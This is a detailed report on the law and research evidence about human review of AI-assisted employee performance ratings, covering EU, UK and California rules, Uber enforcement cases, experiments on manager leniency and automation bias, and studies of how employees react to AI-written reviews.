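The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for the employment uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027. An employer can therefore run a scoring system today without meeting Articles 14 and 26, but the GDPR still applies. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says employers must also already take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with these systems.

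The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Few other rules address the possibility that a reviewer may stay silent because disagreeing is risky for her.

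A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how the individual decisions its systems make affect workers, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation and to a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons. If a worker asks for a review of a decision, the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. These rules do not cover an ordinary employer's annual appraisals, but the directive is a useful model for an employer designing its own appeals process.

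### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, reports that the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) gives the same definition in the parallel rules for law enforcement. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an employer must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

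Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, describes the change as one from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer may generally automate a significant decision if it tells the employee about it and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and these limits can matter when a score reflects sick leave.

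In the EU, a nominal human review can make a dismissal unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, the employer may be able to dismiss first and offer human review afterwards, when the decision is harder to reverse, which makes the later review more important.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that, for human involvement to be meaningful, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO published more detailed draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 29 May and that the final version was expected in the summer. The draft shows how the ICO interprets the law but does not have the standing of final guidance.

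### California and other US states

California has two sets of rules that directly concern human review. One comes from the state's privacy agency and has an effective date of 1 January 2026, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*. Businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on those decisions. These rules cover pay, promotion, demotion and dismissal, but only at businesses large enough, or dependent enough on personal data, to fall under California's consumer privacy law.

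The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the business does not have to give employees the notices, access and opt-out rights that the rules otherwise provide. These requirements are close to the European guidelines, but they are binding.

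The other is Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, according to HR Dive. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's federation of unions sponsored SB 947 and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

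The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its duties depend on how much the employer relied on the software to discipline or dismiss someone:

- An employer may not rely *solely* on the software.
- An employer that relies *primarily* on it must have a person corroborate the decision. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the software and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the software used.
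- An employer that relies on it less than that has neither duty.

The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. The law does not define "primarily", and it does not cover ratings, raises or promotions unless they are part of a disciplinary decision. It defines an automated decision system as one that issues "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, so it is debatable whether the law covers a language model that drafts three paragraphs about an employee.

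Legislators weakened the bill through amendments. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have banned using customer ratings as the only or main input to employment decisions and given workers a right to a copy of their own data from the last 12 months. The current version omits the ban and gives workers only a description of the data. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves, as shown by the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

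Before SB 947 was signed, Senator Jerry McNerney's office said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that the bill would be the first such law in the country. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in discipline, discharge or promotion, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for these decisions, but it does not require a person to review the result. California's civil rights regulations on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, also address discrimination.

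### How a nominal review could still pass

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires of the person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Real influence on the result, with authority and competence (guidelines) | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including performance evaluation | Competence, training, authority and support | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
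| Platform Work Directive | Platform work only | Power to override, and protection for using it; a person must decide on suspensions and terminations | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Genuine influence before the decision takes effect (regulator's reading) | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions by covered businesses | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of other information, authority | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
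| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroboration if the employer relied primarily on the software | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

Most of these rules require a reviewer who can change the result, and most also require the reviewer to understand what she is reviewing. None sets a minimum time per case. The Platform Work Directive comes closest by requiring enough staff. A manager with the right training and job title could satisfy the wording of several of the others even if she had twelve reviews to approve by noon.

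SB 947 has the plainest gap, because it lets a reviewer corroborate the software's output with "data that was collected or used to produce" it. If the software that measured communication by meeting attendance gives an employee a low score, the reviewer can open the attendance log, see that she missed the meetings, and confirm the score. The log is accurate, but it doesn't measure how well she communicates. The reviewer would need to know how the software measured communication to recognize that the score is misleading, and the law does not require reviewers to have any particular training.

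The law also accepts a supervisor's evaluation as corroboration and does not exclude one that a language model drafted from the same records used for the score. An employer can close this gap by asking for at least one source the software did not use, such as the employee's own account or a sample of her work.

The AI Act has a different gap. Article 26 requires an employer to assign oversight to capable people, but it does not require them to examine every rating. One well-trained personnel specialist could oversee 5,000 scores by watching for unusual patterns. That might catch a fault that affects a whole department, but it would miss most individual errors. The GDPR would still require someone to take a real part in any significant decision about one of those employees.

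Violations of Article 22 and the California privacy rules are hard to prove. An employer can write a policy that gives managers full authority and tells them to consider other evidence, but an employee has little means of showing that her manager neither used that authority nor considered other evidence. The Amsterdam appeal ruling matters because the court expected Uber to demonstrate the review. Similarly, under SB 947, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. The burden of proof can matter a great deal, as it did for the Meta employees, who could not rebut their employer's account of its layoffs.

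### Enforcement so far

Most known enforcement on human review at work concerns Uber. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling against the company in October 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* report, the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, because it had not given them the information the earlier order required. Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day of delay.

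The Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* that the fine concerned accounts Uber deactivated without any human intervention. Some drivers lost access temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and others lost it temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The deactivations over ratings are especially relevant to employee evaluation, since customer ratings are also a common input to performance scores.

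Uber disputes the findings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* reports that the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022. Uber said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

These cases are about drivers, whose accounts software could switch off directly, so they are weaker guidance for an office where a manager meets the employee and signs the review. Dutch courts may also examine pay. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation acting for drivers claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting the pay for each ride and allocating rides without human intervention.

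After contact with more than 30 employers, the UK's ICO found that employers often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither document is about appraisals, but employers that do not check automated hiring decisions may not check automated appraisals much more carefully.

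California's penalties will be small by comparison. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation, so an employer that dismissed 100 people without corroboration would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, but only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case. The law's effect on employers' behaviour will therefore depend largely on how many cases those officials bring.

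## How managers respond when a system proposes a rating

A manager who receives a proposed rating can make two opposite mistakes. She can accept a wrong score without checking it, which is automation bias, or reject a correct score because it is unwelcome, usually because it is low and she would have to defend it to the employee. The legal tests of human involvement mostly address the first mistake. A manager who raises every low score to avoid an awkward meeting could pass many of them, since she clearly has the authority to change the result and uses it.

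Researchers have tested both mistakes mainly in experiments with invented employees and job applicants, and more often in hiring than in appraisal.

### Why low scores are unwelcome

Managers were lenient long before software proposed ratings. *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, an article in BusinessThink from the University of New South Wales business school, says that 60% to 70% of employees typically receive one of the top two grades. Rilke and Sliwka compared published rating distributions from several firms and found that managers rarely used the lowest two of five grades. Good hiring could explain part of this, because it leaves a firm with few poor performers, but it can't explain why raters in the typing experiment gave higher scores once a worker's bonus depended on them.

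Rilke and Sliwka describe a model by the economists Prendergast and Topel, in which a supervisor wants to be accurate but also cares about the person she is rating. A simple way to write the result is

*r* = *m* + *b*

A supervisor's rating can be written as *r* = *m* + *b*, where *m* is her best estimate from the evidence and *b* is what she adds out of concern for the employee. Software that supplies better evidence can improve *m* but doesn't change *b*. If her estimate is 2.5 and she adds half a point, the employee gets a 3, however good the evidence was. A supervisor who simply dislikes confrontation will also add to the rating.

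Familiarity may make *b* larger. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarises a study in which supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had supervised for longer, even though the system limited how many employees could receive each grade. This is a correlation, and people who stay longer may also be better at their jobs.

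### What happens when an algorithm proposes the low rating

*Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, reports an experiment on how managers respond to a rating recommended by an algorithm. *The Accounting Review* published the paper online in January 2026, according to the University of Western Australia, where Lin teaches. The researchers asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee. An algorithm scored the employee's relationships with customers and recommended a rating, which the researchers randomly set to high or low.

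The study also varied what the managers could change. Some could change nothing, some could nudge the final score up or down (output adjustment), and others could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback (process adjustment). The managers could use the algorithm's rating or rely on their own judgement.

UNSW BusinessThink reports that about 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, compared with about 42% when it recommended a low one. The 18-point gap is large, but many managers still rejected a high rating or accepted a low one.

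Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and generally did not think the algorithm was technically flawed. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, an earlier version that the researchers presented at a conference in 2022, attributes the gap to this worry. The evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because the researchers assigned the ratings at random but could not assign the worry. The employee was also hypothetical, so the worry may well be stronger in a real appraisal, where the manager usually has to keep working with the person.

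Managers who could change the final score were no more likely to use a low rating than managers who could change nothing. This is surprising because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found that people whose pay depended on their forecasts were considerably more likely to choose an algorithm if they could modify its results, even when only very small changes were allowed.

UNSW BusinessThink's explanation is that changing the number doesn't help a manager understand where it came from. She still doesn't know what data the algorithm used or whether it took account of this employee's situation. Another possible reason is that a small correction may bring a forecaster closer to the right number, which is what she wants, but raising a 2 to a 2.2 does very little for a manager who dreads telling an employee the score.

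Process adjustment did work: when managers could change the weights, 63% used the low rating, about the same as the share who used the high one. The researchers attributed this to managers feeling that they understood the algorithm after they changed a weight and watched the score move. Its reasoning also seemed closer to their own. Neither the time they spent experimenting nor their general sense of autonomy explained the result.

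Process adjustment made no difference when the recommended rating was high. UNSW BusinessThink describes this as motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions more critically. Managers who liked the score had no reason to ask how the algorithm had produced it.

The exact percentages are uncertain. If the researchers divided the 242 managers evenly among the six combinations of two ratings and three levels of control, each group had about 40 people. In a group that small, a result of 63% is compatible with a true figure from about 48% to 76%.

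### Why more use does not mean better ratings

Using a low score more often improves ratings only if the score is right. If an algorithm has marked someone down for a month of sick leave, managers who refuse to use its score get the rating right. The employee in this experiment was hypothetical, so there was no real performance to compare the ratings with.

Process adjustment also gives managers a new way to be lenient. Suppose a customer-relationship score is 70% survey results and 30% repeat business. An employee has a 2 out of 5 for surveys and a 4 for repeat business, so her score is 2.6. If her manager swaps the two weights, the score becomes 3.4. The manager has raised the rating by 0.8, but because the algorithm still calculated it, it looks more objective than if she had overruled the software. An employee on another team with identical records would still have a 2.6.

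An employer could prevent this by having managers agree on the weights before they see anyone's score and apply the same weights to everyone in the same job. However, managers would no longer see how their changes affect a particular low score, and seeing that may be what made them feel they understood it. It is unknown whether process adjustment would still work under this rule.

Managers can also feel that they understand an algorithm when they don't. A manager who cuts the weight of meeting attendance from 40% to 20% learns how much attendance affects the communication score, but not that attendance is a poor measure of communication. Adjusting the weight could even make her more confident in a bad score.

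### How much say people would give the software

*Trust and AI weight* (2025), by researchers at Jinan University in China, looked at what people want before they see any score. It surveyed 111 MBA students about hiring and another 210 about performance evaluation. The paper calls them managers, but only 56% of the first group and 60.5% of the second held management jobs.

The students read about a company in which a manager and an AI agent each score a person, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. They used a slider to choose the AI's weight, from 0% to 100%. On average, they gave the AI a weight of 42% for hiring and 49% for performance evaluation. Earlier research that the paper cites had found only 25% to 30%. The students' choices varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points in the evaluation study.

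In the evaluation study, students who trusted AI more gave it more weight (a correlation of .56). The researchers measured trust and weight in the same questionnaire and varied neither, so the study can't show that trust caused the higher weight. It also can't show how the students would have reacted to an unwelcome score.

A fixed weight applies to high and low scores alike, but it doesn't prevent selective use if the manager sees the software's score first, because the manager can enter a score that offsets it. Suppose the software's score has a weight of 49%, and it gives an employee 50 out of 100. A manager who wants her final score to be 70 can enter 89. If 70 is the correct score and the manager honestly enters 70, the software's mistake pulls the result down to 60.

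### Accepting bad recommendations in hiring

The clearest evidence that people adopt a system's faults comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 online participants in the United States screen applicants for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

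Each participant first chose without recommendations and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations and based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés.

Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white applicants for high-status jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. For high-status jobs, severe bias towards non-white applicants made them about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants.

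These participants had little reason to resist the AI. The four main applicants were equally good, so following it was a harmless way to break a tie in any single case, and participants earned the same flat fee whatever they chose. The harm appears only across many decisions, as it does in appraisals. If software scores part-time staff slightly too low, a manager with one part-timer on her team will see a plausible score, and only someone who compares hundreds of scores can see the pattern.

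*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which a total of 1,403 students and personnel staff judged whether applicants met a fixed list of criteria, so each judgment could be scored as right or wrong. Most participants also received advice, a quarter of which was wrong. In the experiment with personnel staff, people with no advice were right 68.2% of the time. Those with advice, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI, were right 71.4% of the time when the advice was correct and 55.9% when it was wrong.

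Each piece of wrong advice hurt performance about four times as much as each piece of correct advice helped it. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people did about as well overall as they would have with no advice. People who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as people who followed correct advice, so asking managers whether the software seems reliable is a poor way to find its errors.

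### Making both mistakes at once

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found both failures in one experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

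Some professionals decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "generic" model that used gender and nationality or a "fair" model that left them out. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected the recommendation.

Despite the warning, people were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

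The European Commission's own summaries emphasise different parts of this. EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) said that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the system was designed to be fair. Both statements can be true if each system had only a modest influence. That would be a much weaker effect than in the American experiment, perhaps because these professionals had money at stake and had stated their own preferences before seeing any recommendations.

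### When managers overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happened when managers at 15 firms overruled a hiring test. The firms hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs, and had introduced an online test that graded applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher grade.

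The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires after testing began. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people. The difference matters in these jobs because half of workers leave within about 99 days and the first weeks are paid training.

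After the test was introduced, job stays also lengthened less at locations where managers often overruled it. They became about 26% longer at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer where the rate was one standard deviation higher. In a smaller set of firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the exceptions brought in more productive workers.

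This was not an experiment. The researchers also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held when they tried to rule this out, for example by looking only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. But the findings are averages, so they don't show that any particular exception was a mistake.

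### What carries over to appraisal

A recruiter knows an applicant from a résumé and perhaps an interview, while a manager may have watched an employee work for a year. The manager is therefore more likely to know something the software missed, and her overrides should be better informed. But she also has to keep working with the person she rates, which gives her a much stronger reason to be lenient. The recruiters Hoffman and colleagues studied were unlikely to manage the people they hired.

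It is also harder to tell whether the manager or the system was right in appraisal than in hiring, where a firm can count how long a new hire stays. An appraisal rating changes what happens next, since an employee who gets a generous rating and a raise may stay longer because of them.

If managers question the scores they dislike and accept the rest, their response will depend on both the score and whether it is correct:

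| Software's score | Manager's likely response | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low and correct | Resists it | Often too high |
| Low but wrong | Questions it | Often corrected |
| High and correct | Accepts it | Correct |
| High but wrong | Accepts it without checking | Too high |

Under this pattern, most of the remaining errors make ratings too high, even if the software is equally likely to err in either direction. This prediction comes from experiments and assumes that managers want to give high ratings. A manager who wants someone to leave may welcome a low score and fail to check it.

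### Remedies and the evidence for them

Having managers enter their own rating first should keep them from anchoring on the software's, but it can also lead them to give the software's rating too little weight. Similarly, Harvard Kennedy School, in a summary of 2025 research by Iris Bohnet, Oliver Hauser and Ariella Kristal, warns that managers who see an employee's self-rating may lean towards it.

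Rating an employee before seeing the system's proposal only partly protects a manager from its influence, because advice can change people's minds even after they have decided, as Cecil and colleagues point out. Rating first also does little to reduce leniency, since a manager who has already entered a 4 may defend it harder when the software proposes a 2.

Explanations have often failed to help people reject bad advice. Cecil and colleagues highlighted the parts of a résumé that had most influenced the AI, and in another experiment showed charts of how well the applicant met each criterion. Average accuracy was 74.3% with the charts and 72.6% without them, and the highlighting made even less difference. Neither reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that understanding a score makes managers more willing to use it, but this doesn't help them reject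 a wrong one, and a good explanation of a faulty score may only persuade more managers to accept it.

Bias training has weak support too. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, and suggests that companies could include such tests in training. Wilson and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself, where they found an overall interaction between job status and task order, but none of the follow-up comparisons between particular groups was statistically significant.

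Many employers already use calibration committees, in which senior managers compare ratings across teams and can change them. A committee can notice that one manager has given everybody a 4, although it can't tell from the ratings alone whether she is lenient or has a very good team. UNSW BusinessThink suggests that committees could strengthen the effect of process adjustment, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. Committees may also treat the software's score as neutral because it is the only measure that covers every team. Members who have never met an employee will find it hard to spot an error in that employee's score.

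Humphreys recommends that employers monitor selective overrides, which they can do by comparing how often managers accept high and low proposed ratings. To have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as 60% versus 42%, an employer would need roughly 120 proposals of each kind, far more than one manager reviews in a year. The employer can look for a pattern across a department, but it shouldn't accuse a manager of leniency just because she rejected two low scores out of three.

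Rejecting more low scores than high ones does not prove that managers are lenient. If the software counts leave as low output, its low scores will be wrong more often than its high ones, and good managers should reject more of them. The employer has to check a sample of cases against the records, including high scores that managers accepted, because nobody had a reason to question those. Managers who know the employer is counting their rejections may also start accepting low scores they believe are wrong.

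The professionals in the European experiment asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A workable rule would let a manager depart from the score in either direction if she can name a relevant fact that the software missed or got wrong. For example, she could raise a rating because the software missed that the employee trained two new colleagues in May, but not to avoid upsetting the employee.

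## How employees react to who wrote the assessment

An employee usually receives her manager's rating with a few paragraphs of text. She can judge whether the text is accurate, but she may also care who wrote it. "You should contribute more in meetings" could come from a manager who sat through those meetings or from a language model that expanded three bullet points. Researchers have mostly used vignette experiments to study how much this matters.

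### Same text, different author

The disclosure effect is the difference between the groups' average reactions when these experiments change only the review's stated author. If people who think a manager wrote the review rate it 5 out of 7, and people who think an AI wrote it rate it 4, the effect is −1.

These experiments leave out any real difference between the texts. A language model might write a clearer review than a tired manager, or it might invent 25 days of absence. An employee's reaction to an actual AI review depends on both its quality and its author, and the experiments measure only the effect of the author.

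An employee who learns that her manager sends out AI-written reviews unchanged also learns that he spent almost no time on hers. She might react just as badly if he had asked a human assistant to write it. To separate dislike of AI from dislike of a careless manager, researchers would need a comparison group that reads that a human assistant wrote the review.

### Four ways to produce one review

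Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a review from a supervisor. The review praised the employee for meeting deadlines and completing administrative tasks, and advised her to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. Each participant read one of four descriptions of how the supervisor produced feedback: he wrote it himself, wrote it and then refined it with AI, reviewed and approved a text that AI had written, or sent the AI's text unchanged.

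The table shows the average answers to three of the nine measures. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| How the supervisor produced the review | Relationship with the supervisor (1–7) | Willingness to correct mistakes (1–7) | Psychological closeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it himself | 4.69 | 6.02 | 2.89 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 4.22 | 5.56 | 2.54 |
| Approved an AI text | 3.98 | 5.18 | 2.15 |
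| Sent an AI text unchanged | 3.23 | 4.43 | 1.67 |

Participants rated how the same mild criticism would affect the relationship with the supervisor, from 1 (greatly worsen it) to 7 (greatly improve it), with 4 as the midpoint. Those who read that the supervisor wrote the review himself expected the relationship to improve a little. Those who read that he approved an AI text expected almost no change, and those who read that he sent an AI text unchanged expected the relationship to get worse.

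The unchanged AI text did significantly worse than the supervisor's own text on every measure except rumination, which was how much people thought they would dwell on the feedback during the day. The supervisor's text with AI refinements also did better than the unchanged AI text on those eight measures. The AI text approved by the supervisor did better than the unchanged AI text on only three: the relationship, closeness, and willingness to go to the supervisor with professional questions. Approval did not significantly increase people's motivation or their willingness to correct mistakes. The two mixed methods did not differ significantly on any measure.

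The paper is inconsistent about whether approval makes an AI text as acceptable as one the supervisor wrote. Its results section reports no significant differences between the two, but its discussion section says that a few remained, mostly in how people saw the relationship. The published averages support the discussion section. The two groups differed by 0.74 points on closeness, while the paper counts a gap of only 0.48 points between the approved and unchanged AI texts as significant, with groups of similar size. The 0.71-point gap on the relationship scale is also significant when calculated from the published statistics. Approval therefore seems to recover only part of what the supervisor loses by letting AI write the review.

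Marót and colleagues describe AI-refined text as comparable to text the supervisor wrote alone, but the study was too small to establish this. The gap between the two on the relationship scale was 0.47 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.9. A manager who uses AI to polish her own text may still slightly harm her relationship with employees by saying so.

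### Reasons for caution about the sizes

Only 123 of the 192 participants (64%) correctly identified how the supervisor had produced the review, though about 25% would have been right by guessing. Including people who misread the description blurs the differences between the groups, and the effects were larger among the 123 who got it right. However, those 123 may have been more attentive or more interested in AI than the others, so their answers are not necessarily a better estimate for employees in general.

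Other features of the study probably exaggerated the effects. Participants had to name the source of the feedback just before they rated their reactions, which reminded everyone of it. Few employees have to say who wrote their review before they read it. Marót and colleagues acknowledge that the prominence of the label, or participants' guesses about what the researchers wanted, may have inflated the gaps.

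It was also a convenience sample, since the researchers recruited people through social media and their own contacts. The average participant was 32, and two thirds had a degree. Most measures used a single question. The closeness measure used four, but one referred to "the person giving feedback", which is ambiguous when the supervisor only forwarded an AI text, so some people may have had the software in mind.

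The order of the four averages is more believable than their exact values because it was the same on all eight measures with significant effects. People reacted best to the supervisor's own text, then to his text with AI refinements, then to the AI text he approved, and worst to the AI text he sent unchanged.

### Writing a review and checking one

Ozturk and Joyce (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration*, found a similar order when they compared four stated sources for an identical review. The more sceptical participants were of technology, the lower they rated the quality of the feedback, even when it was attributed to a human alone. The decline was steepest when the stated author was AI alone, much smaller when AI supported a human author, and in between when a human checked the AI's work afterwards.

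Sceptical employees may therefore accept a manager who uses AI to help her write, but her approval of a text written by AI will only partly reassure them. Ozturk and Joyce suggest this is because a manager who writes with AI's help remains the author and is accountable for what she wrote. They measured perceived quality, so their result doesn't show whether employees would get on better with their manager or work harder.

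Marót and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about AI expected to ruminate more, whoever had written the review, but anxiety was not significantly related to any other reaction. This doesn't contradict the result on scepticism, since someone may fear that AI will take her job because she thinks it works well. The reported analysis also adjusted for anxiety but didn't test whether anxious people reacted more strongly to AI authorship in particular.

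Human checking may have even less effect when software makes a decision about money. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, had 189 American online workers read about a company's year-end bonuses. In one version, an algorithm set the bonuses alone, and in another, the personnel team could adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. In a third, the team decided but could consult an algorithm, and in the last, the team decided without one.

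People found the two processes driven by the algorithm less fair than the two driven by the team, by about half a standard deviation. Newman and colleagues conclude that people saw the 10% adjustment as much like no human involvement. But they report statistics only for groups of processes, without comparing the adjustable algorithm to the algorithm alone. The adjustment could still have a small benefit, especially since fewer than 50 people read each version.

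A 10% limit would leave a manager little room to correct a serious error, so these participants had good reason to be unimpressed. Similarly, Marót and colleagues' participants read only that the supervisor reviewed and approved the text, and an employer would describe a nominal review the same way. They did not read that he had compared it with his notes and rewritten two paragraphs. Employees might react better to a substantive review if they had evidence of one, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

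The amount of AI help also seems to matter. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida showed 1,100 people emails from managers, highlighting the parts AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall. HR Dive reports that more than eight in ten considered supervisors sincere when they had used a little help, compared with 40% to 52% when they had used a lot. The emails were not appraisals, and real emails don't highlight AI's contributions. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* adds that people found the AI-assisted messages professional but still doubted the sender. Employees can therefore lose trust in a manager even when a review is well written.

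### Why people thought algorithms were unfair

Earlier experiments compared a human evaluator with an algorithm that worked alone. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) reports one of the best known, run in September 2016 with 228 American online workers and four workplace scenarios. In one scenario, either a manager or an algorithm evaluated a customer-service employee from the content and tone of his calls. Participants rated the fairness of the manager's evaluation at 6.11 out of 7 and the algorithm's at 3.39. They rated their trust at 5.00 for the manager and 2.48 for the algorithm.

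Lee had predicted that people would find the algorithm fairer in this scenario, because a manager has more room for bias. Participants didn't, and their comments explain why. Most of those who read about the algorithm doubted that a computer could judge tone or human interaction, and some worried that a couple of bad days would lower Jayln's score. When the task was to assign machine maintenance from data on past breakdowns, people found the algorithm about as fair as the manager.

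Newman and colleagues named this concern "algorithmic reductionism". They argue that people expect an algorithm to quantify or ignore qualities such as leadership, and then to judge what remains out of context. In their first experiment, 199 people read about a company that chose half its workforce for promotion or layoff. They rated the fairness of the choice at 4.92 when managers made it and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They thought managers and the algorithm gave similar attention to measurable factors such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less to leadership, attitude and potential, although they thought it considered more factors in total (about 7.5 compared with 6).

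Describing the process in more detail did not remove the concern. In another experiment, 197 students read about a sales department where employees record a video explaining their achievements and difficulties. In the scenario, an algorithm analysed both the video and the sales figures, but students still rated it less fair than a manager who used the same material (3.87 against 4.35). In a study of video interviews, explaining the criteria made the evaluation seem fairer only when a human did it. An employer that publishes its software's criteria may therefore gain less goodwill than it expects, although employees still need the criteria to challenge a score.

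Newman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies and found the smallest effect. They emailed the staff of a large private university about a new way of deciding raises, pay cuts, promotions and layoffs. The university never adopted the proposal, but the staff knew that changes to personnel practices were coming, which made it more believable than most vignettes. The 1,654 people who completed the survey rated an algorithm at 3.35 for fairness and a human resources team at 3.52.

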